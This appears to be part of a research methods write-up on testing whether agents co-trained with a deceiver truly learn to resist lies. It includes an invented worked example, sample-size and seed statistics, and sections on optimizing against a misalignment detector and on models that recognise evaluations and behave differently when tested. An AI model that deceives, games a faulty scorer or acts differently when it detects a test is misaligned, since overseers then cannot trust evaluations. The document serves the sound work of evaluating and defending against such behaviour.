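A team should start by comparing the scorer's grades with the game log, which takes almost no compute. Training a new attacker can take as much compute as the original run, so the team should do it only if the claim passes every less demanding test. The team also needs to save copies of the listener and the deceiver throughout training, because most of the later tests depend on them.

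| Test, cheapest first | What it needs | Result that ends the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth gap | Training logs | The true success rate hasn't risen |
| Deception rate | Logs and a few unchanged listeners | The deceiver rarely tries to mislead, or its attempts would rarely have worked |
| Sensitivity | Recorded honest and deceptive messages | The late listener tells them apart no better than the early one |
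| Altered conditions | New games between frozen agents | The improvement is as large without lies as with them |
| Cross-play | Frozen agents from other stages and runs | The improvement disappears against unfamiliar deceivers |
| Retrained attacker | New training runs | The early listener does just as well under attack |

If the true success rate hasn't risen, the reward curve can't be used as evidence, but the listener may still have improved if the deceiver improved just as fast. A team that suspects this should go straight to the sensitivity test. If there was hardly any deception, the team could try again with a better deceiver. If sensitivity hasn't risen, that is direct evidence against the claim, provided the test had enough messages to detect a useful gain.

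None of the easy-to-run tests can confirm the claim. For example, a listener could pass the first three by learning one deceiver's style of speech. Cross-play is still needed when self-play results are good. He et al. found that GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 37% of games when the same model played the villagers and 89% when other models did. The 37% comes from 60 games, so it could be off by about 12 points, much less than the 52-point difference.

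### What each explanation predicts

The six explanations for a rising reward predict different results across the tests.

| Explanation | Ground-truth gap | Deception rate | Sensitivity | Altered conditions | Cross-play | Retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection | Steady | Steady or higher | Rises | Larger gain with lies than without | Late listener does better against early and unfamiliar deceivers | Does less damage than to the early listener |
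| Weaker deceiver | Steady | Falls, or lies fool unchanged listeners less often | Steady on the same messages | Early and late listeners lose equally to the same lies | Early listener does as well as the late one | Wins back the gain |
| Convention | Steady | Any | Steady on messages without the cue | Gain disappears when the cue changes | Gain disappears with unfamiliar crewmates | Imitates the habit and wins |
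| Suspicion of everyone | Steady | Steady | Steady, but the criterion falls | Replacing honest messages hardly matters | Better against liars, worse among honest agents | Gains little by lying |
| Flaw in the scorer or shaping reward | Grows | Any | Steady | Gain disappears when the faulty reward is set to zero | Reward rises but true success doesn't | Does as much damage as to the early listener |
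| Other skills | Steady | Any | Steady | Same gain with and without lies | Late listener does better against every deceiver | Does as much damage by lying as before |

The team needs to test the agents on honest messages to tell whether they detect lies better or just distrust every message, and on games without lies to tell whether they also improved at other skills. A real run will usually partly match several rows, so the team has to estimate how much of the rise each one accounts for.

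### An invented training run

All the figures in this example are invented. In each game, a listener hears one accusation, which is a lie 60% of the time. The listener saw nothing itself and must accept or reject the accusation. A language model grades each decision from 0 to 1, and the average grade is the training reward. It rises from 0.70 to 0.88, and the team claims the listener has learned to resist deception.

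**Ground-truth gap.** The game log shows that the share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 80%. The gap between the reward and the true success rate therefore grew from 5 to 8 points, so more generous grading accounts for 3 of the 18 points by which the reward rose.

**Deception rate.** The deceiver lied equally often throughout training, but it became less convincing. Three unchanged listeners built from other models believed 50% of its early lies and 41% of its late ones. The late deceiver still fooled the early listener with 35% of its lies. Perfect resistance could therefore have raised the success rate by as much as $0.6\times0.35=0.21$, so a large real gain was still possible.

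**Sensitivity.** Both listeners judge the same recorded accusations, with lies from the late deceiver.

| | Early listener | Late listener |
|---|---|---|
| Lies rejected | 65% | 90% |
| Honest accusations rejected | 20% | 35% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1.23 | 1.67 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0.23 | −0.45 |

The late listener is better at telling lies from truth and also more suspicious. To separate these effects, the team takes the early listener's stated probabilities and lowers its threshold for rejecting an accusation until it rejects 35% of honest ones, as the late listener does. At that threshold, the early listener rejects 80% of the lies. Its success rate against the late deceiver rises from 71% to $0.6\times0.80+0.4\times0.65=74\%$ through suspicion alone. The late listener's success rate is 80%, so better judgement accounts for the other 6 points.

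When the team replaces each accusation with one from another game, both listeners' sensitivity falls to about zero. Both were therefore using what the accuser said, and the gain didn't come from speaking order or some other cue. When the team rewords every message neutrally, the late listener's advantage in sensitivity shrinks from 0.44 to 0.33, so perhaps a quarter of its improvement came from recognising how this deceiver talks.

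**Cross-play.** The team plays 4,000 games for each pairing.

| | Early deceiver | Late deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Early listener | 65% | 71% |
| Late listener | 74% | 80% |

The weaker deceiver accounts for 6 points and the changed listener for 9, whichever the team swaps in first. The late listener succeeds 73% of the time against deceivers from four other training runs, compared with 66% for the early one, so most of the listener's 9-point gain carries over.

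In the retrained-attacker test, the team trains five new deceivers against each frozen listener and tests the most successful on new games. The early listener's accuracy falls to 57%, below the 60% it would get by rejecting everything, and the late listener's falls to 68%. The late listener's sensitivity to its attacker's lies is 0.91, compared with 0.64 for the early listener, so it is still better at detecting lies, but by a smaller margin.

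| Source of the rise | Share of the 18 points |
|---|---|
| More generous grading | 3 |
| Weaker deceiver | 6 |
| More suspicion | 3 |
| Better judgement | 6 |

The claim is partly true. The listener did become better at detecting lies, but this explains only about a third of the rise in reward. (The exact split depends on the order of calculation. Measured against the early deceiver, suspicion accounts for about 4 points and judgement for 5.)

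The added suspicion could also make the listener less accurate where lies are less common. If only 20% of accusations were lies, the late listener would be right 70% of the time and the early listener 77%. Raising the late listener's threshold until it rejected only 20% of honest accusations would bring its accuracy to about 80%. A team planning to use this listener among mostly honest agents should therefore keep the trained model and raise its threshold.

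### How many games

The team played 4,000 games per pairing because small differences take a surprising number of games to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the sample size. For two separate sets of games with true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, it reduces to

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

games per listener. The constants allow a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and give an 80% chance, known as 80% power, of detecting a real difference of this size. Telling a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes

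$$7.85\times\frac{0.25+0.24}{0.01}\approx385$$

games per listener. Telling 71% from 74%, the effect of suspicion in the invented run, takes about 3,500.

Testing both listeners from the same starting positions reduces the number of positions the team needs, because some positions are easy for both listeners and others are hard for both. If the two listeners' results had a correlation of 0.3, the team would need about 270 positions instead of 385.

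Replaying a position helps less than adding a new one. In Miller's illustration, where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against making a model's answers less random to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variance.

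These calculations assume that each result is independent, which messages from one game are not. They come from the same speakers and concern the same events, so a listener that misreads the situation may misjudge most of them. If there are $m$ messages per game and their results have a correlation of $r$, then $N$ messages contain about as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With 20 messages per game and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 messages are worth only 208. Measuring a change in sensitivity to within ±0.2, which takes about 1,000 independent messages of each kind, would then take about 4,800 of each.

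A team can take one message from each game, or use clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation within games and can be much larger than ordinary ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, as though the test had about a ninth as many questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for such calculations.

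### How many training runs

However many games the team plays, they all test agents from the same training run. Another run with a different random seed might produce a much better or worse listener. With $S$ training runs and $n$ games for each, the variance of the overall average is about

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{game}}^2}{Sn},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between runs and $\sigma_{\text{game}}$ is the spread between games within a run. Playing more games reduces only the second term.

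Suppose the team in the invented example repeats its experiment with five seeds, and better judgement adds 6, 9, 1, 7 and 2 points, an average of 5. The margin of error would be about ±0.8 points if all 20,000 games per condition were treated as independent, but treating each run as one observation gives a 95% interval of 0.8 to 9.2. The method probably helps, but the effect could be trivial or large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". With only the first run, the team could describe that listener but would know very little about the training method.

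Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed that results from a few runs can be misleading. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and checked what researchers would have concluded from smaller samples. One algorithm was probably better than another that had scored higher in published comparisons. They recommend bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by taking many random resamples of the runs and recalculating the average for each. The intervals worked well with ten runs but were too narrow with three.

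That success depended on combining results from many games, and Agarwal and colleagues consider the bootstrap less useful for a few runs on a single task. The interval of 0.8 to 9.2 uses Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small number of runs but assumes that their results roughly follow a bell curve. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but suggests the t-distribution where its assumptions hold. The bell-curve assumption would fail if the agents learned to judge messages in most runs but settled into a convention in a few, so the team should publish every run's result along with the interval.

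Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but less so for measuring resistance to deception. If one listener in five believes almost anything, people relying on the method need to know.

When several sources of variation matter, a statistical model can estimate them together. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to separate sources of variation and estimate how difficult each test item is. Here, the sources would include the listener, the deceiver, the training seed and the starting position.

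### Keeping the tests out of training

Before training begins, the team should choose its tests and main comparison and state the results it expects. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. A team that chooses its main result after seeing the data can nearly always find something encouraging.

The team should also decide in advance which checkpoint, or saved version of the agents, it will judge. If it picks the one with the best test score, it is optimizing for the test, just as training optimizes for reward. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60%, and the team tests each on 400 games. The best will score almost 65% on average, through luck alone. Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem in published work, where some researchers reported the highest score reached during training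 and others the final score. On the Atari games, this choice affected results more than the choice of algorithm did.

How much harm selection does is a matter of dispute. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that choosing with a test puts much less pressure on it than training on it. In its example, only 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train a model to pass, it may simply learn to evade the test, leaving the chance that it is aligned at about 10%. If they instead discard each failure and try a fresh idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned:

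$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=0.5.$$

The calculation holds only if each attempt is tested once. Suppose 10% of runs produce resistant listeners, and the team tests 20 checkpoints from each run, looking for any that pass. If the test's errors were independent, a run without resistance would have an 88% chance of producing at least one pass, and a run with a passing checkpoint would have only an 11% chance of being truly resistant. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble one another, so the true figure would lie between 11% and 50%. Selecting checkpoints by their test results weakens the test less than training against it does, but enough selection can still remove most of the test's value.

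A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training objectives already include many partial measures of alignment, and that the measures developers leave out determine how well they can measure the result. A team could therefore train on belief surveys, choose checkpoints with one set of recorded messages, and reserve a second set for the verdict. It should use the reserved set only once. If the results influence the next run, that run needs a new set.

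The reserved games should use new starting positions. In Park's experiment with teams of programming agents, two teams raised their true pass rate on training problems by 13 to 15 points over 240 steps, but neither improved on new problems between steps 120 and 240. Park didn't test the teams on new problems before step 120, so they may have made real progress earlier. Even so, success on the training problems would have overstated what they learned after step 120.

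### Agents that recognise a test

A model can still recognise a test that was kept secret from the training algorithm. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from ordinary conversations better than chance. Telling 35 models that a grader would assess the response lowered their compliance with harmful requests by an average of 4.8 percentage points. But telling models that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points, so the mention of grading wasn't the only wording that made them more cautious.

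*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It also cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The size of the problem therefore probably varies by model and task.

For co-trained agents, the team can make the test games look like training games and compare behaviour in both. If a deceiver makes false claims in 60% of training games but only 40% of test games under the same rules, it may be recognising the test, and the results will overstate the listener's resistance to deception. Similar rates are reassuring, but the agents could still behave differently outside both settings.

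### What to publish

Casey and colleagues' *Four Bridges* experiment offers a good model for reporting. Each language model played the informed agent in 49 runs against the same mix of opponents, and the deception rates come with intervals. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of 6%, for example, has a 95% interval of 2% to 17%, which shows readers how little 49 runs can establish. A report that claims deception resistance should include at least:

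- the reward formula, a separate curve for each part of the reward, and the true success rate on the same episodes;
- the agents' instructions, how often the deceiver tried to mislead, and how well its messages worked on unchanged listeners;
- the numbers of deceptive and honest messages, with the hit rate, false-alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion before and after training;
- the results with altered messages, including games without lies and games with the honest messages replaced;
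- all four win rates for the early and late agents, and the result against each unfamiliar deceiver, including the worst;
- how many attackers the team trained, how much the best one gained on new games, and whether the same method could defeat a listener with a known weakness;
- the numbers of games and training runs, the result of every run, and intervals that account for both;
- when the team fixed its tests, how it chose the checkpoint, and the result of every test it ran, including those that didn't support the claim.
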